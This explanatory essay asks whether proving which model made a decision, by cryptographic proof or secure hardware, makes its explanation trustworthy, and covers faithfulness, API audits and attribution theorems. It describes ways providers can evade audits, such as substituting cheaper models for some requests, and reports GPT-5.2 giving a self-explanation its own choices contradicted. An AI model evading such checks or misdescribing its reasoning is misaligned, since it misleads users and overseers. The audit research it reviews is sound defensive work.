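# Can a user trust a black-box explanation when the model that produced it is verifiably the one in use?

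## What is the user shown, and what would it mean to trust it?

Lenders and other organisations use machine-learning models to make decisions about people. To those people the model is usually a black box, because they can see its input and output but not how it got from one to the other. Explainable AI is research that tries to make such decisions understandable. Many of its methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that come from a separate computation, usually run after the model has answered. Somebody chose that computation, set its parameters and decided what to pass on, so the person who receives the explanation has reason to ask how far to rely on it. Cryptographers and chip makers have built ways to prove which model gave an answer, and users may hope that such a proof also makes the explanation more credible.

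### Alice's loan

Suppose that Alice, who earns $40,000 a year, asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model estimates her probability of default, and the bank refuses because the estimate is above its cut-off. Its letter gives the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists this phrase among the stock reasons on the sample form in the US credit rules. The letter comes with a proof, which Alice's phone checks in a moment, that the model that scored her is the one the bank registered with its regulator. For Alice's purposes, the bank could build the proof on either a commitment, which is a short published string that binds the bank to fixed model weights without revealing them, or a signed statement from secure hardware.

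The bank is the provider, which runs the model and issues the explanation. It can see the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), every other applicant's result, the software that produced the explanation, and any explanations it generated and threw away. Alice, the user, can see her own application, one decision, one reason and the proof. An auditor is an outsider who checks the bank's work, such as a regulator's examiner or a university researcher. Depending on what the bank or the law allows, an auditor might send the model thousands of applications and compare the answers, or even inspect the weights.

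*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) describes this kind of arrangement with two functions. A prediction function *f* maps an application *x* to a decision *f(x)*, and an explanation function *e* maps the same application to an explanation *e(x)*. Alice has *f(x)* and *e(x)* for one application, and her proof is about *f*.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers the same situation, in which a bank with a confidential model has turned down a customer. The paper points out that an applicant could take a revealing explanation to court as evidence of discrimination, which gives the bank a motive to provide one that nobody can contest. But a bank acting in good faith can also send Alice a false reason by choosing a poor method, and she could not tell the difference.

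The law already sets requirements for the letter. A US lender that turns an applicant down must tell her its "principal reasons". The official commentary on that rule, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) recount in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the CFPB declared in 2022 that lenders who use complex algorithms must give accurate reasons like any other lender, then withdrew the declaration in 2025. The statute and the commentary still stand. A real case like Alice's reached the EU's highest court from Austria, where a mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's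 credit standing as too low. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the customer has a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision.

### Three explanations that Alice might get

The bank's phrase about income is terse, and several different procedures could have produced it.

A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as income or time in the current job, a number for its contribution to the output. Alice's might read: "Your score is 30 points below our benchmark; income accounts for 18 of those points, card balances for 9 and time in your job for 3." LIME and SHAP are two popular methods. LIME, as Yadav and colleagues describe it, samples points around Alice's application, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight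 on the points closest to hers. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Its numbers always add up to the gap between the score and a fixed baseline, which is why the 18, 9 and 3 points add up to 30.

A lender can turn such a list into a legal notice by keeping only the top entries. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one such procedure, which Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail. It groups related features into factors an applicant would recognise, divides the gap between her score and an approved reference applicant's score among those factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

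A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Barocas and colleagues give an example that fits Alice: "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the general form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have accepted her at £45,000. The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without describing the model's internal workings, so a bank can provide it and keep the model secret.

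If changing Alice's income to $45,000 is the smallest change that flips the answer, then the model must also refuse every application that differs less from hers, as Dasgupta and colleagues observe.

Principal reasons and counterfactuals both leave out most of the model. In practice, lenders give no more than four principal reasons, and Barocas and colleagues stress how much power the lender gains from choosing which features to mention.

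The bank may also have a language model write the reasons as prose: "Your present income leaves little room for the repayments on a loan of this size, particularly with the balances you already carry on your cards." Sometimes a conventional credit model makes the decision and the language model only writes the explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), for example, the language model's prompt contains the three features with the largest SHAP values, the applicant's details (where possible beside figures for accepted applicants), the predicted probability of the bad outcome and the threshold for it. The language model has no other information about the decision, and Alice's proof about the credit model does not cover it. In other cases, one language model both decides and explains. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cautions that the same process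 then produces both the answer and the explanation, with no separate access to how the answer was produced.

### Faithful and plausible

What Alice needs from any of these sentences depends on how she plans to use it. Wachter and colleagues list three purposes: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. Trusting the explanation means acting on it in one of these ways, for instance by dropping a complaint or working overtime for a year to reach $45,000.

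An explanation deserves a user's trust only if it is true of the model, and it can sound right without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish these two properties in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Its faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

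Now suppose that the registered model relies heavily on ZIP codes. For loans of this size, it requires an income above $90,000 a year from applicants in Alice's part of town, but only $38,000 from those across the river. "Income insufficient" is a very plausible reason, since Alice does not earn much and lenders care about income. It is also partly true, because she would have got the loan with an income of $90,001. But the sentence about $5,000 more is false. The model would still have refused her at $45,000, though it would have accepted her at $40,000 with an address across the river. If ZIP codes in this city track ethnicity, the letter also leaves out the fact she would most want to contest. Shanklin and colleagues warn that a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected characteristic.

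Reading the letter more carefully would not help Alice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who could tell by reading it would already understand the model and need no explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

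Language models make the gap harder to notice because their explanations can be fluent and persuasive yet miss the computations that shaped the output, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. For example, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive straight on, citing the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

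Researchers have not agreed on a single test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg relate it to the model's reasoning process, and Shanklin and colleagues to its behaviour for a particular input. Mayne and colleagues ask whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. "Faithful" can reasonably cover all three senses, meaning that an explanation is true of how the model behaves or reaches its output. This definition still leaves a question open, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with a small arithmetic example.

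Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and high card utilisation, which together raise her log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, though either alone adds nothing. She also has a past delinquency, which adds 3, and several recent credit inquiries, which add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice that lists two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. The notice is accurate if it claims that these factors carry the largest shares of the score, but not if it claims that they are the ones most worth correcting. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is commonly required but incompletely specified.

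Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task, or for inputs like the one being explained.

### Five claims that Alice might run together

When Alice's phone reports that the proof is valid, she may feel that the whole letter has passed a check. But the letter and the proof together invite her to believe five things:

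1. The named model answered.
2. The explanation concerns that same model.
3. The bank computed the explanation correctly, meaning that it ran the stated method, with the stated settings, on the stated model.
4. The explanation is faithful.
5. The decision was justified.

Her proof establishes only that the named model answered. Each claim on the list can hold while the next one fails. (The later claims do not guarantee the earlier ones either: a clerk who guessed might hit on the true reason without computing anything, and a refusal can be sound although the letter about it is wrong.)

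The registered model can make the prediction while the explanation describes a different model. For example, the bank could score Alice with the registered model, then run its explanation software on a second model that doesn't use ZIP codes. Yadav and colleagues call this model swapping. They therefore treat using one model for all customers and using the same model for prediction and explanation as separate guarantees that a trustworthy system must provide.

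The bank can use the registered model and still run the software improperly. LIME samples its points at random, so two runs can give different lists. The bank could run LIME twenty times, with settings other than the ones it announced, and send Alice the list that ranks her ZIP code lowest.

A correct computation can still produce an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the bank announces that it compares every refused applicant with an approved one from the same ZIP code and uses a Shapley method to divide the difference in score among the features. Alice's counterpart earns $95,000 and lives on her street. Because the two share a ZIP code, that feature contributes exactly zero, and income accounts for most of the gap. Every number is correct, but Alice comes away with a false idea of why the model refused her. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the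 general point that shares that sum exactly to the difference account for the contrast the lender specified, but do not establish that the lender chose an appropriate reference.

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is bad. If the bank wrote to Alice that it had rejected her application because of her ZIP code, she would know the real reason and have good grounds to object to it. US rules on notices require a lender to disclose the real reason even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example.

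## How can a user verify which model is in use?

A bank that has registered one model could score applicants with another, and Alice's letter would not reveal the switch. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a company that sells access to language models can save money unnoticed by answering with a smaller model when traffic is heavy, storing the weights at lower precision, or returning a cached answer to a similar request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit of 31 commercial services offering Llama, a family of language models with public weights. At 11 of them, the distribution of answers differed from that of the reference weights.

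A provider can give users evidence of which model is in use by attaching a cryptographic proof to each answer, or by running the model on hardware that signs a statement about what it is running. If the provider does neither, an auditor can still compare the provider's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model.

### Commitments and proofs of inference

The bank starts by committing to its weights. In a simple scheme, it picks a random string *r*, computes *c = H(W, r)* and publishes *c*, where *W* is the weights and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The commitment is binding, because the bank cannot feasibly find different weights that give the same *c*. It is also hiding, because *c* tells Alice nothing useful about *W* while *r* stays secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the bank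 can later open a commitment at chosen positions and prove that the values there match it. One common design hashes the weights in blocks, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. To open a block, the bank needs only the few hashes that connect it to the final one.

When Alice applies, the bank runs the model and then proves this statement: "I know a *W* and an *r* such that *H(W, r) = c*, and the model with weights *W* maps application *x* to score *y*." Alice knows *c*, *x* and *y*. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving claims about training, defines the properties such a proof should have. Completeness means that an honest bank can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a bank whose claim is false has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. Zero-knowledge means that Alice learns nothing about the weights or the intermediate results beyond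 the fact that the claim is true.

To build the proof, the bank rewrites the model as equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. Matrix multiplications become series of multiplications and additions. The bank replaces functions that are hard to write this way with lookups in a fixed table of permitted input–output pairs. It must then show that it knows intermediate values that satisfy every equation.

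Checking all the equations would take Alice's phone longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues describe a shortcut, the sumcheck protocol, which suits neural networks because each entry of a matrix product is a sum. The protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a low-degree polynomial. A prover who starts from a false total has to keep every answer consistent with it, and the random numbers almost certainly make that fail. In practice the bank usually derives the random numbers by hashing its own messages, so Alice receives a finished file and doesn't have to exchange messages with the bank.

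The provider does most of the computation. The smallest inference example that Xia and colleagues list is GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which takes 21.8 seconds to prove on a server without a graphics processor. A credit model with a few thousand weights requires far less arithmetic, so its proofs should be much faster, and the delay is negligible for a lender that takes days to send a letter.

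Proofs are harder to produce for larger language models, although proving times have fallen fast. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. Using a system named zkLLM, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a whole inference on a model of that size. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to verify. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's per parameter and token, or roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds a token for its 32-billion-parameter test model. Part of that gain comes from a faster graphics processor, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. For FlashProve, an efficient system that does hide them, Song puts the proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times what a production server needs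 to read the prompt. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's claim, from a blog post without peer review, to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. They warn that the published figures rest on different hardware, security levels and input lengths, so the comparison is rough. A chatbot provider would probably have to send the proof some time after the answer.

A valid proof supports only the statement the provider encoded, which may be narrower than the user supposes. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models. They swapped the service details around an ordinary proof of inference in six ways, and the proof stayed valid every time. Their scheme, which ties the proof to the request, the weights and the configuration, rejected every swap they tried. Without such a tie, a provider could replay an old result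 or attach it to somebody else's request.

The model in the proof may also differ slightly from the one in service. Most systems prove an integer version, whereas commercial services use floating-point numbers, and the rounding can change the text. Song proposes leaving the service as it is and proving only random samples of the computation. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, *k* samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The default setting uses a σ of one half and 315 samples, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, corrupts far more than half of the computation. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

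Alice does not have to trust the bank or any chip maker if she has a proof that binds her own application to the bank's answer. She still relies on the mathematics behind the proof system, the software that checks the proof, and whoever gave her *c*. It matters that the bank registered its commitment with the regulator, because a bank that could send each customer a different *c* could use different models for different customers and still give each of them a valid proof.

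### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. As the machine starts, the hardware records hashes, called measurements, of the software it loads. The serving program can also hash the weights file and add the result to the measurements. Unless someone has set it up to do this, the measurements identify the program but not the model.

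To check the machine, Alice's phone sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with the measurements, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The phone checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker and compares the measurements with the published values for the registered program and weights. The random number prevents the bank from replaying an old signed record. The record can also contain a public key that the program created inside the protected area. The program signs its answer with the matching private key, so Alice can tell that the answer came from the protected area and not from a second machine.

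Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip only signs a short record and the model runs as usual. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that industry and academia develop security features of this kind for AI chips. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a survey's judgement that trusted-hardware designs can be deployed today.

In return, Alice has to trust the chip maker, which according to Song means trusting its root keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). Anyone who stole a root key could sign for a machine that does not exist. A provider also has physical access to its own hardware and plenty of time to attack it. Attestation works only on chips with the right features, which Song says excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

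The measurements are hashes, so someone has to establish which program each one represents. If the bank publishes the source code, an auditor can read it, compile it and check whether the hash matches. If the bank keeps the program secret, Alice knows that the bank is running the program with that hash, but she has to trust the bank's description of what the program does.

### Comparing an API with a reference copy

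Even without the provider's cooperation, an auditor can sometimes check which model is in use. For example, several companies sell access to the same open-weight language model through an API, an interface that other programs send requests to. The auditor can run a genuine copy of the model and compare its answers with the API's. This would not help Alice, who has one decision from a secret model and no copy of it.

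Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently, and an auditor has to compare distributions of answers. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) test whether the API and a reference copy have the same distribution of answers for every prompt. They send each prompt to the API once and to the reference copy many times. They score each answer by where its tokens rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then record the API score's position among the reference scores as a number between 0 and 1. If the models are the same, these numbers are spread evenly over many prompts, and a standard test measures how uneven they are. The prompts look like normal traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the audit and route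 it to the genuine model.

The auditor rejects the hypothesis if the positions are clearly uneven. Otherwise, the auditor has found no difference, which does not prove that there is none.

Current tests easily detect when a provider replaces the model for every request. Wang and colleagues compare which tools models call when several would do equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo for sending an email. They sample each model 50 times in each of 20 such situations and compare how often it picks each tool. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models and never produced a mismatch when a model was compared with itself. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of claimed and substitute models, with each audit using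 250 requests and costing less than five US cents.

Verification is harder because honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They set different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the wording is), discourage repetition to different degrees, and may add instructions. Each choice changes the text without changing the weights. When Wang and colleagues added such instructions, two tests based on wording, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, wrongly flagged an honest provider 53% and 67% of the time. A test based on tool choices gave a false alarm in 7% of cases, though this trial covered only five models. Miao and colleagues also found that changed settings can trigger a rejection, and they say their test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval or tools.

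Verification also depends on what counts as the same model. Zhu and colleagues treat a copy with lower-precision weights as a substitute, while other researchers accept it as a variant of the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of providers that claimed to offer the same model, and its test, IRIS, flagged 14 of the 15 as different. The paper attributes the differences to precision and low-level software. Before accusing a provider, an auditor has to decide which differences are acceptable.

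In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) test the hypothesis that some legitimate configuration of the claimed model produced the answers. For each of 200 responses, they calculate how improbable the text is under the claimed model, compared with what the model would typically write. They then find the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero, which removes much of the effect of legitimate settings, and count the responses that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected level. To set the alarm threshold, they repeat the procedure on text from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and take the most lenient result.

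They tried this on 26 endpoints, each a different provider's service for one of two models. Based on the providers' documentation and a short probe, all 26 appeared to serve the advertised model. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

Allowing for honest variation makes a test less sensitive, and a provider can take advantage of that by substituting only some of the answers. If *P* is the distribution of answers from the claimed model and *R* that of the substitute, the auditor sees the mixture (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*. When ε is 10%, only about 20 of 200 responses come from the substitute, and many of those may look perfectly normal. Meanwhile the threshold has to tolerate a few odd responses from honest providers, between five and eight in the trials by Mei and colleagues. Their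 results with 200 requests, for a provider that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B, show how much depends on the substitute:

| Model that secretly answers some requests | Length of response | Detected at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
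| Previous Qwen release, developer's own platform | up to 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 400 tokens | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Mei and colleagues constructed these mixtures from real responses and had not observed actual providers serving them. Doubling the budget to 400 requests raised the 33% in the first row to 62%, but did not raise the figure for the previous release on its developer's platform.

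IRIS can also estimate how much traffic a provider diverts to a substitute model. It prompts the API for random digits, coin flips and short strings, which each model produces with its own biases, and counts answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. Suppose that 2% of the genuine model's answers are unusual, and 42% of the substitute's. If 12% of the API's answers are unusual, the substitute is handling (12 − 2)/(42 − 2), or a quarter, of the requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. The 85% figure covers only pairs of models that the probes separate well enough. A provider could also easily recognise a string of requests for random digits and send those to the genuine model while still diverting other requests.

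*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which uses the short summaries of their reasoning that some language models show to users. The auditor assigns each model a secret set of words, about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it writes summaries. The provider agrees to use the add-on, and the auditor then counts how many words in a summary belong to the claimed model's set. In tests with four small open models, where a different model answered half of the requests, the method caught on average between 97.5% and 100% of the substituted summaries, depending on the subject, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection on mathematics problems to 79%.

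This test uses a summary as evidence of which model wrote it. A summary containing the words the test looks for would pass even if it misdescribed the model's reasoning, while an accurate summary without those words would fail. According to the paper, a passed test also does not show where the answer came from if the provider produces the answer and the summary separately.

### What identity leaves out

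Even a perfect identity check usually covers only part of the system that a user deals with. Suppose Alice's bank uses a language model to write its letters. The bank can put a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the customer, in front of her details, such as "Never mention the applicant's address." The weights are still the ones the bank registered, but the instruction changes the letter. Song's scheme commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as its weights, so a user could at least tell that none of these had changed since the provider published its commitment.

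Even when the rule is fixed, sampling lets the bank choose among outputs. As with repeated runs of LIME, it could generate many genuine letters with the registered model and send the one least likely to provoke a complaint. Song excludes from the scheme's guarantees one version of this, in which the provider keeps trying new random values until it likes the output.

Many systems also look up documents and add them to the model's input. If the bank's software retrieves an outdated lending policy, the right model will explain the decision using outdated rules. After the model has answered, a filter may delete a sentence or block the reply. Song's first version does not cover external classifiers or reasoning summaries written by other models, and Song suggests that the provider make a separate commitment for each of those models. That version also does not verify that what outside tools return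 is true. Liao and colleagues start their proof after the software has turned the text into numbers, so the proof would not detect an error in that step.

With a conventional credit model, Alice's proof does not show that the card balances in her application were correct, or that the bank used the same cut-off for her as for everyone else, unless the bank included those facts in the statement it proved. The proof also does not cover the separate program that chose the reason in her letter, so her phone will report a valid proof whichever reason that program prints.

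## Why does a verified model not make its explanation faithful?

Alice's proof establishes that the registered model scored her application. The argument that it does not also vouch for the letter takes five steps:

1. A valid proof fixes which function *f* produced the output. Here, the model behind the bank's commitment *c* maps Alice's application *x* to the score *f(x)*.
2. An explanation makes a further claim about *f*. The sentence about earning $5,000 more, for example, is a claim about what *f* returns for an application that nobody submitted.
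3. Whether that claim is true depends on how it relates to *f*: on what *f* does with other inputs, or on how it arrives at its output.
4. The proof did not check that relation.
5. So the proof can be valid while the explanation is false.

The fourth premise holds because the statement the bank proved does not mention the letter. Alice cannot check for herself whether the letter matches the model, because the commitment hides the weights. Suppose models *f* and *g* both give Alice the score she received, but an extra $5,000 would get her the loan only under *f*. The bank could have registered either model, and Alice cannot tell from the commitment *c* which one it was. Her evidence is therefore consistent with a letter saying that an extra $5,000 would get her the loan, whether that letter is true or false.

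Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A bank that sends a false reason can produce the proof as easily as a bank that sends a true one, so the proof gives Alice no direct reason to believe the letter. It may give her an indirect reason, if careful banks are more likely to register their models. A regulator who later gains access to the registered weights can also compare the letter with the model that refused Alice, because the bank cannot substitute a more favorable model for the inspection.

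### Does it help if the explanation comes from the same model?

Someone might reply that an explanation has special authority when it comes from the model that made the decision. This idea is natural for a language model that answers and then explains itself, since we usually treat people as the best source on their own reasons. It also has some appeal for a credit model, because LIME and SHAP run the model and record its outputs.

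An explanation derived from the model that made the decision can't be describing some other model, but it can still be inaccurate. GPT-5.2 produced its principle about the driving dilemma with the same weights as its choices, yet its choices violated that principle once the researchers swapped the sexes. LIME fits its straight line only to the registered model's outputs, but the line will be wrong if the model's output curves sharply near Alice's application.

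Verifying which model produced an explanation gives a user reason to trust it only if the explanation depends on what the model has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the best-known tests of this, which Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. They studied saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. To see whether the maps would change, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers in one test and trained the network on randomly assigned labels in another. A network trained on random labels could classify handwritten digits no better than chance, but many saliency methods still produced a sensible-looking map for an image of a zero. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

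Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of tasks confounded the results of these experiments, so some failures may reflect the tasks more than the methods. The results also depend on how similarity is measured. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), researchers used a method called SplitLRP to explain an image classifier before and after randomising its last three layers. On two measures of similarity the maps barely changed (about 0.99 and 1.00), but a third fell to around 0.5.

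A method that fails such a check badly shows that an explanation can come from a model yet carry little information about it. Passing is much weaker evidence. *GeoXplain* (2026) reports that attributions for a weather model collapsed completely once its developers had randomised the whole network, but adds that passing does not by itself establish scientific validity. For example, if the sign of every number from a good attribution method were reversed, the results would depend on the weights just as strongly as before, but they would all be wrong.

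### Two models with the same attribution

An explanation may not answer the user's question even when it depends closely on the model and the bank computes it correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves this for a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

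The theorems concern methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the baseline, as the points in Alice's letter did. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two models. If a model is the sum of one curve for income and another for card balances, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute to income the change in the income curve between the baseline and the applicant, and do the same for balances.

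Suppose Alice sees the attribution for income and wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise her score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a hypothesis test. Alice has a rule, which may be sophisticated or partly random, that takes the attribution and outputs "rises" or "falls". The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it outputs "rises" when the score would rise, and its specificity is the probability that it outputs "falls" when the score would fall. Each is calculated for the model in the relevant group on which the rule does worst.

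A perfect rule would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Alice could also ignore the letter and toss a weighted coin that answers "rises" 70% of the time, which would give her a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. However she weights the coin, the two figures add up to 1. Theorem 3.3 in the paper shows that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

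Two simple models show why. Income *t* is measured in units of $40,000, so Alice, who earns $40,000, is at *t* = 1. The baseline is zero income, and a higher score is better. Model A is *f(t)* = *t*. Model B rises with a slope of 2 until *t* = 0.75, then falls with a slope of 2.

| Income | *t* | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
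| $40,000 (Alice) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $50,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Both models give Alice a score of 1 and the baseline applicant a score of 0. Income is the only feature, so by completeness its attribution must be 1 under both models. Integrated Gradients gives the same number by adding up slopes: 1 × 1 for model A, and 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 for model B. But if Alice's income rises to $50,000, her score rises to 1.25 under model A and falls to 0.5 under model B. If the bank's cut-off is 1.2, the raise gets her the loan under model A. Under model B she would be refused, though she would be approved with an income of $30,000.

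Any rule Alice uses receives an attribution of 1 for both models. Suppose it answers "rises" with probability *q*. It is then right about model A with probability *q* and about model B with probability 1 − *q*. Its worst-case sensitivity and specificity cannot exceed these probabilities, so their sum is at most 1. The example extends to many features by linearity, because a model can sum one such curve per feature.

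Both attributions are correct, because Alice's income adds 1 point to her score under either model compared with an applicant who has no income. Her mistake is reading that number as advice about a raise. The proof of identity does not help her, because a bank that had registered model A and one that had registered model B would give her the same score, the same attribution and an equally valid proof.

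A similar pair of models shows that an attribution can fail to reveal whether the bank used a feature at all. One model returns 0 for every income, while the other rises to 1 at *t* = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at *t* = 1. Income receives an attribution of 0 in both, although the second model's score depends heavily on it. This matters for people who want to contest a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to finding spurious features, which a model relies on but shouldn't, and to recourse, meaning what an applicant could change to get a better result.

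A nonzero attribution can also mislead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the predicted outcome. For example, suppose that regular pay predicts whether people repay their loans and overtime pay doesn't, but the application form asks for total pay and overtime pay. A good model will subtract overtime pay from total pay. SHAP will then report a negative contribution from overtime pay for anyone who earns more of it than average, and an applicant may conclude that she should work less overtime. But an extra hour of overtime raises both entries by the same amount, so her score doesn't change.

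The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain pairs like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues call this requirement moderate and note that neural networks easily satisfy it. Few lenders would knowingly choose model B for income, but a flexible model can learn such a dip from sparse data. The shape is also less strange for a feature like the number of credit accounts. If the bank also proved that its score never falls as income rises, Alice could rule out model B. What she can learn from an attribution therefore depends on what else she knows about the model. Someone with access to the model could also query it for the score at $50,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated queries like this can outperform many attribution methods once the question is clear.

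### Are such models rare?

A defender of SHAP can point out that the theorem is about worst cases. It shows that for some models, any rule Alice might use will fail, but the bank's model may not be one of them. A method that misled users about only one model in a million would still be very useful.

In reply, Bilodeau and colleagues prove an average-case version of the result, which has to assume something about how likely different models are. They also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and there too SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing at what the network would do. The experiments are more persuasive than the proof because the networks were trained in the ordinary way and weren't designed to make the methods fail.

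Attributions have done better in other tests. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on each of two small tabular datasets, one on Californian house prices and one on wine quality. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. Then they computed SHAP and LIME attributions and varied the features one at a time to see how the predictions changed.

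The attributions did carry information about these models. For houses, the feature with the highest attribution moved the prediction more than the feature with the lowest in 94% of cases under both SHAP and LIME. For wines, whose chemical features are correlated, this held in 74% of cases for SHAP and 80% for LIME. Spieker and colleagues also compared the full ranking of features by attribution with the ranking by actual effect. The average correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on houses, and about 0.3 for both on wines. For random attributions, it was roughly zero.

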